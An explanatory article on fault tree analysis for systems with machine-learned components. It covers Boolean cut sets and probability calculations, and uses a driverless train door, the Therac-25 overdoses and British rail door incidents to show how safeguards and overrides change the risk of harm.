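# Safeguards in fault trees: what must fail before an AI system's error causes harm

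## How to read a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a particular bad outcome can happen. The analyst writes the outcome at the top, works out which events would produce it, then which events would produce those, and stops at causes that are not worth splitting further. Safety engineers draw fault trees for nuclear power stations, aircraft and spacecraft, to find weak points in a design or to work out what caused an accident. They also draw them for systems that contain a machine-learned model, which is a program that gets its answers from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such a model will sometimes be wrong, and a fault tree is one way to find out what else has to go wrong before somebody gets hurt.

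H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to evaluate the launch controls of the US Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missile (Ericson, 1999). Boeing says it then applied the method to the Minuteman system. In civilian nuclear power, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees to estimate how likely serious reactor accidents were.

A few years later, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the standard textbook, *Fault Tree Handbook*, based on a course they had been teaching to staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NASA's version, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), emphasizes the direction of the reasoning. A fault tree starts from an outcome and works backward to its causes, whereas other methods start from a component failure and follow its consequences forward.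 The analyst can therefore ignore every fault that has no bearing on the outcome, which in a large system is most of them. The Minuteman analysts needed only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch, and according to Vesely and colleagues these covered the whole system.

### A tree with three causes

Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, a mathematical paper on failure probabilities that nobody knows exactly, use a road trip as their example. The trip fails if the phone fails and the car fails too. The car fails if either the engine or the battery does. (Presumably a traveller whose phone works can ring for a mechanic.)

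```
The road trip fails
└── AND
    ├── The phone fails
    └── The car fails
        └── OR
            ├── The engine fails
            └── The battery fails
```

The outcome at the root, "the road trip fails", is the *top event*. The failures of the phone, the engine and the battery are *basic events*, which are causes that the tree does not break down further. "The car fails" sits in between and is an *intermediate event*. The connections between events are *gates*. At an AND gate, the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur. At an OR gate, one of them is enough. A safeguard, like the phone in this tree, is connected through an AND gate.

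Vesely and colleagues describe a second difference between the gates. The inputs of an AND gate jointly cause the event above them, whereas each input of an OR gate is a more specific description of the event above it, not a cause. A car with a dead engine, for example, *is* a car that has failed. This distinction helps the analyst catch mistakes. Suppose somebody puts "the driver leaves the headlights on" below an OR gate, as one version of "the battery is flat". Leaving the headlights on is a cause of a flat battery, not a kind of flat battery, and it drains the battery only if nobody notices for some hours. The tree is missing an AND gate that combines this event with "nobody notices".

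### From the drawing to a formula

Any fault tree translates into an equation of Boolean algebra, the algebra of things that either happen or do not. Let D stand for the failure of the trip, A for the failure of the phone, B for the engine and C for the battery. Write a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR. Then the tree above is

D = A · (B + C)

and multiplying out the bracket, exactly as in school algebra, gives

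D = A · B + A · C

The first line follows the structure of the drawing. The second line lists the combinations of basic events that are enough to ruin the trip. Each product is one combination, either phone and engine or phone and battery.

A *cut set* is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. A *minimal cut set* is one that stops being a cut set if any event is removed. Each of the three basic events here can occur or not, which gives eight combinations. Three of these are cut sets: phone and engine, phone and battery, and all three. The last is not minimal, because the trip would still fail if either the engine or the battery worked. Analysts look first at the minimal cut sets, of which this tree has two. Both contain two events, so no single failure ruins the trip. Both also include the phone, so a second phone is a better purchase than a second battery.

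Boolean algebra departs from school algebra in two places that matter. An event combined with itself is only itself, so C · C = C. And a product disappears if a shorter one already covers it, so C + C · B = C. Both rules come into play if the example changes a little. Say that the phone has no charge of its own and runs off the car's battery. It now fails if the handset breaks (H) or if the car's battery is flat (C), and the formula becomes

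D = (H + C) · (B + C) = H · B + H · C + C · B + C · C = C + H · B

A flat battery now ruins the trip by itself. The drawing still has an AND gate at the top with two branches under it, so a reader who only glanced at it would conclude that two things have to go wrong. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that an analyst can cause the same error by giving one failure different names in two branches, because the calculation will then show a single failure as a double one.

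Dang and colleagues formally define a fault tree as a triple (V, E, t). V is a set of nodes, and E is the set of links between them, which form no loops. The tree has one root. The function t labels every node as a basic event, an AND gate or an OR gate, and a node is a basic event exactly when it has no nodes below it. Each basic event has the value 1 if it has occurred and 0 if it has not. An AND gate takes the smallest of the values below it, and an OR gate takes the largest. If the root's value is 1, the basic events with value 1 form a cut set. For example, if the phone and the battery are at 1 and the engine is at 0, the OR gate and the AND gate both take the value 1, and the trip is off.

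### Putting numbers on the tree

Two rules carry probabilities up the tree, provided that the basic events are independent, so that the occurrence of one makes no other more or less likely. At an AND gate, multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

At an OR gate, it is easier to ask how the event above could fail to occur. That takes the absence of every input, so multiply the probabilities of absence and subtract the result from one:

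P(B or C) = 1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))

Dang and colleagues give the phone a failure probability of 0.8, the engine 0.1 and the battery 0.4. The car then fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the trip with probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368.

When the inputs of an OR gate are rare, engineers add their probabilities. The sum double-counts the cases in which both events occur, so it can only overestimate the risk, which is the safer error in safety work. The approximation is poor with the figures above, giving 0.5 for the car where the true value is 0.46. With an engine that fails one time in a hundred and a battery that fails four times in a hundred, it gives 0.05 where the true value is 0.0496, a negligible difference. Vesely and colleagues consider the sum very accurate for independent events with probabilities below about 0.1.

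People who have just learned to multiply out can wrongly apply the OR-gate rule to products that share an event. In the list A · B + A · C, the two products have probabilities 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The OR-gate rule gives 1 − 0.92 × 0.68 = 0.3744, which is wrong because both products include the phone (A), so they are not independent, even though the three basic events are. The correct calculation adds 0.08 and 0.32 and subtracts the probability that all three things fail, 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.032, which gives 0.368 again. A big tree with many shared events needs many such corrections, and Dang and colleagues note that the exact calculation is in general NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large tree.

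If the basic events are not independent, the rule for the AND gate can badly underestimate the probability that they all occur. In the extreme case where one failure always causes the other, the probability of both is just the probability of the first. Partly for such reasons, experienced analysts distrust very small results. Stamatelatos and colleagues call a top-event probability of one in a billion or less "fictitious" because it generally means that the analyst has overlooked a likelier route to the same outcome.

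### The top event is a harm

Everything in a fault tree depends on the event at the top. In a system with a machine-learned model, that event should be the harm, though it is tempting to put the model's error there. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, works through the example of a driverless train whose doors rely on a camera and a model that detects people in the doorway. The top event is a door trapping a passenger, rather than the model failing to detect one.

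A fault tree that starts from "the model fails to see the passenger" could be correct in every detail and still be useless for judging whether the doors are safe. It would list only reasons for not seeing, such as bad light, a broken camera or a wrong prediction from a good picture. The pressure sensor in the edge of the door would be left out because it does not affect what the model sees, even though it may keep the passenger from being trapped. The tree would also omit an operator switching off the door's safety systems by hand, which can leave the passenger trapped however good the model is.

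*Harm* is injury, loss or damage in the world. A *hazard* is a state that can lead to harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines "hazard" in nearly the same terms and criticizes writers on AI for using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. On the train, the hazard is a wrong prediction that is about to be acted on: the model has found the doorway clear, a passenger is standing in it, and the door is about to close. Harm follows a second later unless the sensor works. The tree must also include the passenger's presence, because the model can't miss someone who isn't there. This ordinary circumstance is neither a harm nor a fault, and is called an *exposure condition*.

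Practice is a little looser than these definitions. Kang's lecture slides, *Requirements and Risks II*, say the top event is typically a violation of a system requirement, and give the example "Vehicle fails to stay within the lane" for a lane-keeping assistant. Strictly, a car outside its lane is only a hazard, since it hurts nobody until it hits a ditch or another car. A tree with this top event leaves out anything that might still protect the driver after the car leaves its lane. But the event does occur on the road rather than inside the lane detector, which is the more important requirement for a top event.

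Vesely and colleagues also advise against choosing a top event so general that the tree becomes unmanageable, or so specific that the tree doesn't give a broad enough view. For example, "the railway injures someone" would be too general, and "the third door traps a left hand" would be too specific.

### The model is a basic event

The analyst has to decide how far down to extend the tree. If the purpose is to calculate a probability, the handbooks recommend stopping at the level where failure data are available. Stamatelatos and colleagues quote a maxim of the trade on this point, "too much detail, too much uncertainty". For example, a pump has a record of failures, so "the pump fails" can be a basic event. Splitting it into bearings and seals would only replace a known number with several guesses.

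*Planning for Mistakes* recommends entering a machine-learned model's failure as a basic event, which is not divided further, because engineers can rarely say why a model made a particular wrong prediction. They do know many general reasons why models err. A model may have learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them and so mistake a dog in the snow for a wolf, or its training data may have contained no children or unicyclists. But engineers can rarely tell which of these reasons produced a given error. People can find and fix the causes of problems around the model, such as a broken camera or a badly lit platform, so these problems get their own places in the tree.

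The model's error is a basic event in the tree, but it is not random. The method is borrowed from mechanical engineering, where parts such as axles and relays fail by chance at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails systematically, with the same input triggering the same fault each time. Khlaaf concludes from this that fault trees and other techniques from hardware safety are unsuitable for AI systems. The premise is hard to dispute, and *Planning for Mistakes* illustrates it well with an obstacle detector that is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Both can be true if one passenger in ten thousand uses a wheelchair. A single failure probability of 0.0001 would then average over many people who are in no danger from the model and a few whom it misses every time.

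That is a serious objection to the probability estimate, but much less so to the tree's logic. A passenger in the doorway, a model that misses the passenger and a pressure sensor that fails form a cut set whatever the reason for the miss, and Vesely and colleagues stressed in 1981 that a fault tree is a qualitative model, which analysts can choose to quantify. An analyst who knows that the detector can't recognize wheelchairs can also give that failure its own basic event, with a probability close to one, but a blind spot that nobody has found yet is harder to handle.

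## Without a safeguard, one wrong prediction is enough

Suppose that the doors of the driverless train depend on the camera and its model alone. The door edge has no pressure sensor, and nobody is watching the platform. If the model finds the doorway clear, the door closes. The tree for this door is a cut-down version of the one in *Planning for Mistakes*:

```
The door traps a person
└── AND
    ├── A person is in the doorway
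    └── The system finds the doorway clear
        └── OR
            ├── The model makes a wrong prediction
            ├── The camera is broken
            └── The light is too bad to show the person
```

Let H stand for the harm, E for the person in the doorway, W for the wrong prediction, C for the camera and L for the light. Then

H = E · (W + C + L) = E · W + E · C + E · L

This gives three minimal cut sets with two events each, as the tree for the road trip did. In that tree, both events in each set were failures, so no single failure could ruin the day. Here, one of the two events is a person being in the doorway, which is normal. Each set contains only one fault, along with one exposure condition, and is therefore a *single-fault cut set*. Anyone who judges the door by counting the events in its cut sets will think it is twice as well protected as it is.

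The wrong prediction is the hardest of the three faults to get rid of. A designer can make the door stay open when no picture arrives or when the picture is too dark to use. But a wrong prediction looks the same as a right one, and *Planning for Mistakes* points out that a system that could easily tell them apart would have little need for the model.

### Which predictions count as wrong

A model that detects a passenger in an empty doorway delays the train but traps nobody, so that error does not belong under W. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, distinguish the accuracy of a model's output from its safety and argue that an accurate output can also be hazardous. In their example, a car keeps its lane by measuring the distance to the painted lines. If roadworkers have moved the lane and the old lines are still faintly visible, the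 model may locate the old lines perfectly and steer the car into a car in the next lane.

Similarly, the train door model might correctly find the doorway clear half a second before a passenger steps into it. So the analyst should read W as "the system acts as if the doorway were clear when it is not", even if a test would have marked the model's answer correct.

### The general case

Now let the system have any number of safeguards, n, and let S1 be the event that safeguard 1 fails when it is needed, S2 the same for safeguard 2, and so on. To keep the formula short, let W cover the broken camera and the bad light as well. If the only way to the harm is past every safeguard, then

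H = E · W · S1 · S2 · … · Sn

Each safeguard adds one more thing that has to go wrong. Take them away one at a time and the product gets shorter, until at n = 0 it is

H = E · W

Nothing fills the gap that a missing safeguard leaves. In some systems the exposure condition drops out too, because it always holds. A lane-keeping assistant, for instance, works only in a moving car, and a moving car usually has somebody in it. E then always has the value 1, and since 1 · W = W,

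H = W

When someone is exposed to the hazard and there is no safeguard, the top event and the wrong prediction always occur together. This is what it means to say that a wrong prediction "causes harm" in a system without safeguards. If a door closes on an empty doorway, no one is exposed, so the wrong prediction does not cause harm.

Fault-tree software has symbols for such circumstances. A *house event* can represent something that is normally expected to occur, according to PTC's *House Event*, a help page for one of these programs. The analyst switches it on to give it a probability of 1, or off to give it 0. A *conditioning event* represents a circumstance that holds only some of the time. ReliaSoft's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes it as a condition or restriction that can apply to any gate.

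When somebody has switched a safeguard off, its failure is also a constant. The failure is certain, so S1 has the value 1, and E · W · 1 is E · W again. A door with a disconnected pressure sensor is logically the same as a door that never had one. A sensor with a cut cable or an alarm that rings in an empty room also adds no protection. In each case, the drawing still has a branch for the safeguard.

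How the analyst enters this in the tree makes a difference. Say that the sensor fails to act if it is switched off (O) or broken (B), so that

H = E · W · O + E · W · B

If the sensor is off and the analyst sets O to "true", the first product shrinks to E · W. This makes the second product redundant, so it drops out, and the list correctly contains one single-fault cut set. If the analyst instead leaves O in the tree as an ordinary event with a probability of 1.0, the total is almost the same, but the list still has two products with two faults each, so someone looking for single points of failure would find none. The handbook on internal events from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a section on choosing between "true" and 1.0.

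### What the average hides

Some invented numbers show how such a door might perform. Let a person be in the doorway at one closing in 1,000, and let the model miss one such person in 10,000. Then the door traps somebody once in

1,000 × 10,000 = 10,000,000 closings

which sounds very safe. But a hundred trains with twenty doors each, stopping five hundred times a day, close their doors a million times a day. That railway would trap a passenger every ten days.

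The miss rate in this calculation has to be the share of *occupied* doorways that the model labels clear. Overall accuracy can be high even when the miss rate is also high. If 999 doorways in 1,000 are empty, a program that always answers "clear" is right 99.9 percent of the time but misses every passenger.

Now suppose the model always misses wheelchair users, who make up one in 10,000 of the people in doorways, and never misses anybody else. The average is still one trapping in ten million closings. But for a wheelchair user W is always true, so H = E, and the door closes on her every time she is in its way. If she makes about a thousand doorway crossings a year commuting by train, and on one crossing in a thousand she is still in the doorway when the door starts to close, she should expect to be caught about once a year. A passenger who faced the average miss rate would expect to be caught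 about once in ten thousand years. Trying again won't help the wheelchair user, because the error is systematic.

The average may also be too low. Wheelchair users probably take longer to board than other passengers, so they make up a larger share of the people in the doorway at closing time than of passengers overall. If they are one in 10,000 passengers but one in 2,000 of the people in the doorway when the door closes, the true rate is one trapping in two million closings, five times the first estimate. An engineer who measured the miss rate on a fair sample of passengers would not notice, because the people the model misses are in the doorway at closing time more often than their share of that sample.

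An attacker can also deliberately cause the kind of error that results from the blind spot. *Safety*, another chapter of the textbook on machine-learned software, shows a stop sign that a model misclassifies as a speed limit sign because of a few small stickers. A miss rate measured on ordinary signs can't be used to estimate how often the model will misclassify that one. In cars with no other protection, the stickers make W true for everyone who drives past.

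### What is left for the designer

Without a safeguard, the designer can still make W rarer, make E rarer, or make H less bad.

Most effort goes into making W less likely, because data scientists are trained to improve accuracy. A model with a tenth of the misses would trap a passenger every hundred days instead of every ten. But the gain has a limit, because the camera and the light have cut sets of their own. If they hide one person in 50,000, a perfect model still leaves one trapping in fifty million closings. Each remaining miss also does as much damage as before. *Safety* borrows the example of a flammable gas tank from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases the gas in time may be a better investment, even with thinner walls.

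Exposure is often easier to change than the model. Driverless trains usually run on fenced track, so few people stand in front of one, and an obstacle-detection model has fewer chances to miss somebody. *Planning for Mistakes* lists the fence among its guardrails, but the fault tree for a collision can equally well represent it as a lower probability of E. Reducing exposure is less useful at the doors, because a railway can't do much to keep passengers out of doorways.

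The remaining factor is severity. Engineers usually rank risks by multiplying likelihood by severity, so a frequent error can be acceptable if it does very little harm. A door that closes slowly and has a soft edge may only bruise someone. An action that somebody can undo is better still. If a smart thermostat picks the wrong temperature, the resident turns it back and is soon comfortable again.

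Some products don't need a safeguard. An email program that suggests replies will often suggest a silly one, but this usually causes only a moment's irritation. In the fault tree for "the user sees a useless suggestion", a wrong prediction is the only fault needed, and that is acceptable. *Planning for Mistakes* similarly accepts full automation where confidence in the predictions is high, where mistakes do little harm, or where something else limits the damage.

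In the tree for "an offensive reply goes out to a customer", the user is a safeguard as long as the program only suggests replies, because the user must also fail to notice what the reply says. If a later version sends the replies itself, the user's failure drops out of the tree. The model makes the same mistakes as before, but one of them is now enough to insult the customer. A designer who wants to do without safeguards therefore has to check every top event that matters, not just the mildest one.

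### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes what happened when Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) left safeguards out of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that could kill. The Therac-25 used no machine learning, but its software produced wrong results for certain inputs, and the machine acted on those results.

The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. X-ray mode needed a beam current about a hundred times as strong, because the beam had to hit a target and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson identifies a turntable in the wrong position as the basic hazard of such machines, because it lets the strong beam through without its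 filter.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits that monitored the beam independently of the computer, and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent unsafe operation. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this on the Therac-25 and relied largely on software checks instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the eleven machines in use gave six patients massive overdoses.

The best-understood accidents happened in Tyler, Texas. On March 21, 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a flaw in the program kept it from detecting most changes made during that time. One part of the software read the corrected letter and set the turntable for electrons, while another part kept the beam settings for X-rays. The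 software apparently had no check that compared the two. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggest that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. In April, the same error gave a second patient in Tyler a fatal overdose.

E was constant because a treatment always has a patient, and the machine had no working safeguard against this error, so H = W. The operator might have prevented a second burst, but her screen showed a dose that was far too low, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

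The error was systematic, like a model's blind spot. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found with the operator's help that it depended on how fast she edited the entry. With practice he could produce it at will, but AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. More than 500 patients had been treated on that machine before the first serious accident, so a failure rate calculated from them would have been reassuring. But the danger was many times greater when an experienced operator corrected that particular slip.

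The case is useful because the Therac-20 contained the same error that killed patients on the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped its breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the students' odd ways of editing the entries, which set off the bug. The protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. The two machines differed in other respects, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it is hard to imagine a much closer real-world comparison of E · W · S with E · W.

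AECL drew a fault tree for the Therac-25 in March 1983 but excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, without justification, and that figure apparently covered only hardware faults. Because the machine depended on its software for safety, the analysis left out an error that could cause harm by itself.

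In April 1986 AECL told its customers to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over the switch. This blocked one single-fault cut set but left others. In January 1987 a machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed another patient, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attributed to a second software defect. Leveson and Turner conclude that there will always be another bug. They also object to blaming the accidents on the software error alone, since poor engineering practice and weak follow-up of complaints contributed. They hold that a dangerous system violates basic engineering principles if one failure can lead to an accident.

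The final repairs in 1987 included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse, whatever the software is doing. Edward Miller, an FDA official, still would not say with certainty that all the dangerous software errors had been found, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

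## How a safeguard enters the tree

In 1987, AECL added a hardware circuit to the Therac-25. The circuit didn't correct the software's errors, but it added an event, S, to the fault tree, so the formula for an overdose changed from E · W to E · W · S.

S stands for the failure of the safeguard. The events in a fault tree are faults and the circumstances in which faults do damage, so a working sensor does not appear in the tree. A box labeled "pressure sensor" is therefore incomplete and should read "the pressure sensor does not stop the door".

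The gate above this event has to be an AND gate, with the model's error as another input. An OR gate would mean that a broken sensor traps passengers on its own, even when the model has seen them and keeps the door open. An analyst who is unsure can ask whether anybody would get hurt if the sensor were broken but the model were right. If nobody would, the two events belong under an AND gate.

### Four ways for a safeguard to fail

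A safeguard can fail because it is absent or switched off (A), because it does not detect the error (D), because it detects the error too late (T), or because its response has no effect (R). One of these is enough, so they go under an OR gate, and S = A + D + T + R. Multiplied out, the formula for the harm is

H = E · W · A + E · W · D + E · W · T + E · W · R

Adding the safeguard replaces the single cut set, E · W, with four cut sets, each with one more event. The system is safer even though it has more cut sets, so the number of cut sets is a poor measure of danger.

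Passenger trains provide examples of all four. They have no learned model, so a driver's decision to close the doors takes the place of the wrong prediction. *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a case from November 2024. The driver of an Elizabeth line train in west London closed the doors while people were still getting on and off, and a door shut on a passenger's hand. The door system did not detect the hand (D). The train also had infrared motion detection in the doorways, which closed the doors automatically after 15 seconds without movement. The driver's command to close the doors deactivates that system (A). An alarm sounds as the doors begin to close, to make people stand back, but this passenger tried to board anyway (R).

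The remaining type appears in RAIB's *Train departed with doors open, Warren Street* (2012). A London Underground train left the station with all its platform-side doors open. A safety system closed them when the train reached 8 km/h, after its front had entered the tunnel (T), and nobody was hurt.

Each type of failure needs its own remedy. A more sensitive door edge would help detect a thin hand, but it would not help if somebody had switched the system off. If the door reaches a passenger half a second after it starts to move, and the safeguard needs seven tenths of a second to detect her and stop the motor, then it acts too late every time (T) and cannot protect her, however rarely its parts break.

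### What each kind of safeguard adds

Some safeguards work only if they detect the error, while others work without detecting anything.

An *output limit* is of the second kind. It restricts what the model can make the system do. Say that a model sets the speed of a train and a short program cuts every request above 60 km/h down to 60. The program does this whether the model is right or wrong, so nothing has to recognize an error. But the limit also does nothing about errors below 60. Let W1 be a dangerous request above the limit and W2 a dangerous request below it. Then

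H = E · W1 · S + E · W2

and the second product is still a single-fault cut set. On a curve that is safe only at 40, a request for 55 goes straight through. The banned-word list that *Planning for Mistakes* suggests for automatic email replies leaves a similar gap, since a reply can be insulting without containing any word on the list.

A *safe default* is what the system does when it gets no usable answer. It usually removes an event from the tree instead of adding one. If the door motor runs only while it receives a "clear" signal, a crashed program stops sending the signal and the door stays open. Again, nothing has to detect the crash. The default doesn't protect against a wrong prediction, because a model that has overlooked a passenger keeps sending "clear". Where stopping altogether would be too disruptive, the default can be a reduced service. A train that loses its lidar, a sensor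 that measures distance with laser light, might continue with cameras alone, more slowly and farther from obstacles. This default does require the system to detect that the lidar has failed.

A *checker* has to detect the error, or at least its effects. In an example from *Planning for Mistakes*, a model controls the speed of a train, and a separate controller brakes if a motion sensor shows that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve. The controller doesn't need to work out the right speed. It adds the event "the controller does not brake in time" to the cut set. Timing matters because the train is already leaning when the controller responds. A checker also needs the authority to overrule the model, since logging a warning does not by itself prevent harm.

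Checkers can also examine the model's inputs. A program might reject pictures that are too dark or blurred, or inputs that look unlike the training data. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that detectors of unfamiliar inputs make mistakes too. A learned model tends to represent only the features needed for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from known ones only in other features, the detector raises no alarm.

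The benefit of a *second sensor* depends on how the system uses it. A spare camera that takes over when the first one fails protects against camera failure, but not against a model that misses someone while the camera is working. To protect against those misses, the system has to combine the outputs of several detectors. Suppose three detectors watch the doorway, each misses one person in 100, and their misses are independent (a large assumption). If the door stays open whenever any detector reports a person, all three must miss the person for the safeguard to fail, which happens one time in a million. If the majority decides, two misses are enough. The tree then has three cut sets, one for each pair of detectors, and the probability of failure is about three in 10,000. The first rule is about 300 times safer, but it also lets any one detector delay the train. If each detector wrongly reports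 a person at one empty doorway in 100, the first rule delays about 3 percent of closings, and the majority rule about 0.03 percent.

*Reversible actions* require somebody to notice the error, but only after it has happened. Suppose an online marketplace blocks a seller because a model misclassified her as a bot. She notices at once, and the marketplace lets her appeal by sending a picture of her identity card. The appeal adds the event "the appeal fails or takes longer than a month" to the tree for "an honest seller loses a month's income", but it doesn't change the tree for "an honest seller is blocked". The tree for a fatal collision has no such event because a death can't be reversed.

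### The train door in full

The driverless train's door from *Planning for Mistakes* has two protections, the camera with its model and the pressure sensor in the door edge. An operator can deactivate both with a manual override. The person in the doorway, labelled E in the tree for the camera-only door, is now labelled P.

```
The door traps a person
└── AND
    ├── A person is in the doorway (P)
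    └── The door closes on the person
        └── OR
            ├── An operator has overridden the safety systems (O)
            └── AND
                ├── The camera side finds the doorway clear
                │   └── OR
                │       ├── The model makes a wrong prediction (W)
                │       ├── The camera is broken (C)
                │       └── The light is too bad (L)
                └── The sensor side does not stop the door
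                    └── OR
                        ├── The pressure sensor has failed (M)
                        └── The sensor's software has crashed (X)
```

As a formula, this is

H = P · (O + (W + C + L) · (M + X))

The two inner brackets multiply out to six products, one for each pairing of a camera-side fault with a sensor-side fault. The override adds a seventh, and P belongs to all of them:

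- {P, O}
- {P, W, M} and {P, W, X}
- {P, C, M} and {P, C, X}
- {P, L, M} and {P, L, X}

Every event in each of these sets is necessary. For example, {P, W} doesn't trap anyone if the sensor is working, because the door reopens when it touches the passenger. Six of the sets contain two faults and an exposure condition. The remaining set, {P, O}, contains only one fault, even though the door has two protections.

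*Planning for Mistakes* proposes two improvements. It seems wrong for a crashed program to let the door close, so the designer changes the default to keep the door open whenever the sensor's software stops responding. X can then no longer contribute to the harm, so every set containing X disappears and four remain: {P, O}, {P, W, M}, {P, C, M} and {P, L, M}.

The other improvement is a second pressure sensor. If M1 and M2 are the failures of the two sensors, the list becomes {P, O}, {P, W, M1, M2}, {P, C, M1, M2} and {P, L, M1, M2}. There are still four sets, but three of them now need three faults. Neither improvement changes {P, O}, because in that case the door's safety systems are off.

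### What the override costs

The override is a *bypass*, a path to the top event that avoids the safeguard. The invented numbers for the camera-only door can show how much it matters. In that example, a person is in the doorway at one closing in 1,000, and the camera misses one such person in 10,000. Suppose that miss rate now covers the whole camera side, the sensor side fails once in 1,000 times when the door needs it, and an operator overrides the safety systems at one closing in 100,000.

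Without the override, the pressure sensor would reduce the risk a thousandfold, from one trapping in ten million closings to one in ten billion. With the override, the risk before the sensor is fitted is

0.001 × (0.00001 + 0.0001) = 0.00000011

and afterwards it is

0.001 × (0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.001) = 0.0000000101

That is about an elevenfold improvement. The sensor has nearly eliminated the paths that go through it, and the override now accounts for 99 percent of what is left. The table compares some further changes for the same railway, with its million closings a day. Every door in the table has an override.

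| Door | Chance of a trapping per closing | One trapping every |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 days |
| Camera and one pressure sensor | 1.01 × 10⁻⁸ | 99 days |
| Camera and two independent sensors | 1.00001 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 days |
| One sensor, camera side ten times as reliable | 1.001 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 days |
| One sensor, half as many overrides | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 196 days |
| One sensor, which the override leaves on | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 25 years |

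Adding the second sensor gains the railway one day, and so does using a far better model. Having the override silence only the camera, as in the last row, is the change worth making. The sensor must then also fail before anybody gets trapped, so the cut set {P, O} becomes {P, O, M}.

These figures optimistically assume that overrides are no more common at occupied doorways than at empty ones. Operators have most reason to override a door that will not close, and a working door will not close on a passenger. If someone is in the doorway in one override in ten, instead of one in 1,000, overrides alone trap somebody once in a million closings, ten times as often as a camera-only door with no override does.

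Operators use such switches when something has already gone wrong. In September 2018 some doors of a Jubilee line train in London opened at Finchley Road station without a command from the operator. RAIB's *Train door incident, Finchley Road, Jubilee line, 1 September 2018* (2019) reports that the operator, while trying to solve the problem, isolated a safety circuit and moved off without checking that the doors had closed. Simon French, the chief inspector, pointed out that the operator had never encountered such a fault before. The train ran to the next station with ten doorways open and about 30 passengers on board, none of whom fell out. It reached 62 km/h and the journey took 56 seconds, according to RAIB's *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019).

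A bypass can also have design faults. The train at Warren Street had sensitive door edges, which should apply the brakes if the doors trap something thin. A later modification added an override for them, but the modification had deficiencies. A recommendation in RAIB's *Train departed with doors open, Warren Street, Victoria Line, London* (2015) concerns why London Underground's controls had not identified or corrected them.

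The override can't always be removed. If the model detects a passenger who isn't there, the train cannot leave, so *Planning for Mistakes* suggests letting a human operator override the model. The safeguard's false alarms create the need for the bypass. Safety engineers therefore treat each safeguard as a possible source of new hazards. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay. Designers who add one have to analyze what happens if it fails.

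### Preventing the harm and limiting it

At Ealing Broadway, the passenger's hand was already in the door by the time the last protections could act. The train has an interlock, a circuit that keeps the driver from applying power until switches show that the doors are in the closed position, but it did not stop the train from moving. A hand is thin, and RAIB's *Passenger trapped in doors and dragged at Wood Street station*, on an accident in 2022, notes that a hand between the doors may neither trigger the obstacle detection nor keep the interlock circuit open. The train dragged the passenger about 12 metres, at up to 7.6 km/h, before another passenger and a member of staff pulled them free. The injury was probably minor.

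The two rescuers do not appear in the tree for "the door traps a person", because the door had trapped the passenger whether or not they acted. They limited the consequences. To represent safeguards like this, engineers use an *event tree*, which starts from an event and works forward, with a branch wherever something may succeed or fail. The nuclear engineers behind the Reactor Safety Study turned to event trees when their fault trees became too large. The branch probabilities here are invented:

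```
The door traps a person
├── The interlock holds the train (0.9)
│       → bruised hand: 0.9
└── The train can start (0.1)
    ├── Somebody frees the passenger in time (0.6)
    │       → dragged a few metres: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
    └── Nobody does (0.4)
            → dragged out of the station: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04
```

The probabilities of the three outcomes add up to one, since every trapping ends in one of them. On the railway with one pressure sensor and one trapping every 99 days, a passenger would be dragged out of the station about once in seven years. Better rescuers would make that rarer without changing how often passengers are trapped. An analyst who entered "nobody frees the passenger" under the AND gate of the fault tree would therefore make trappings look rarer than they are.

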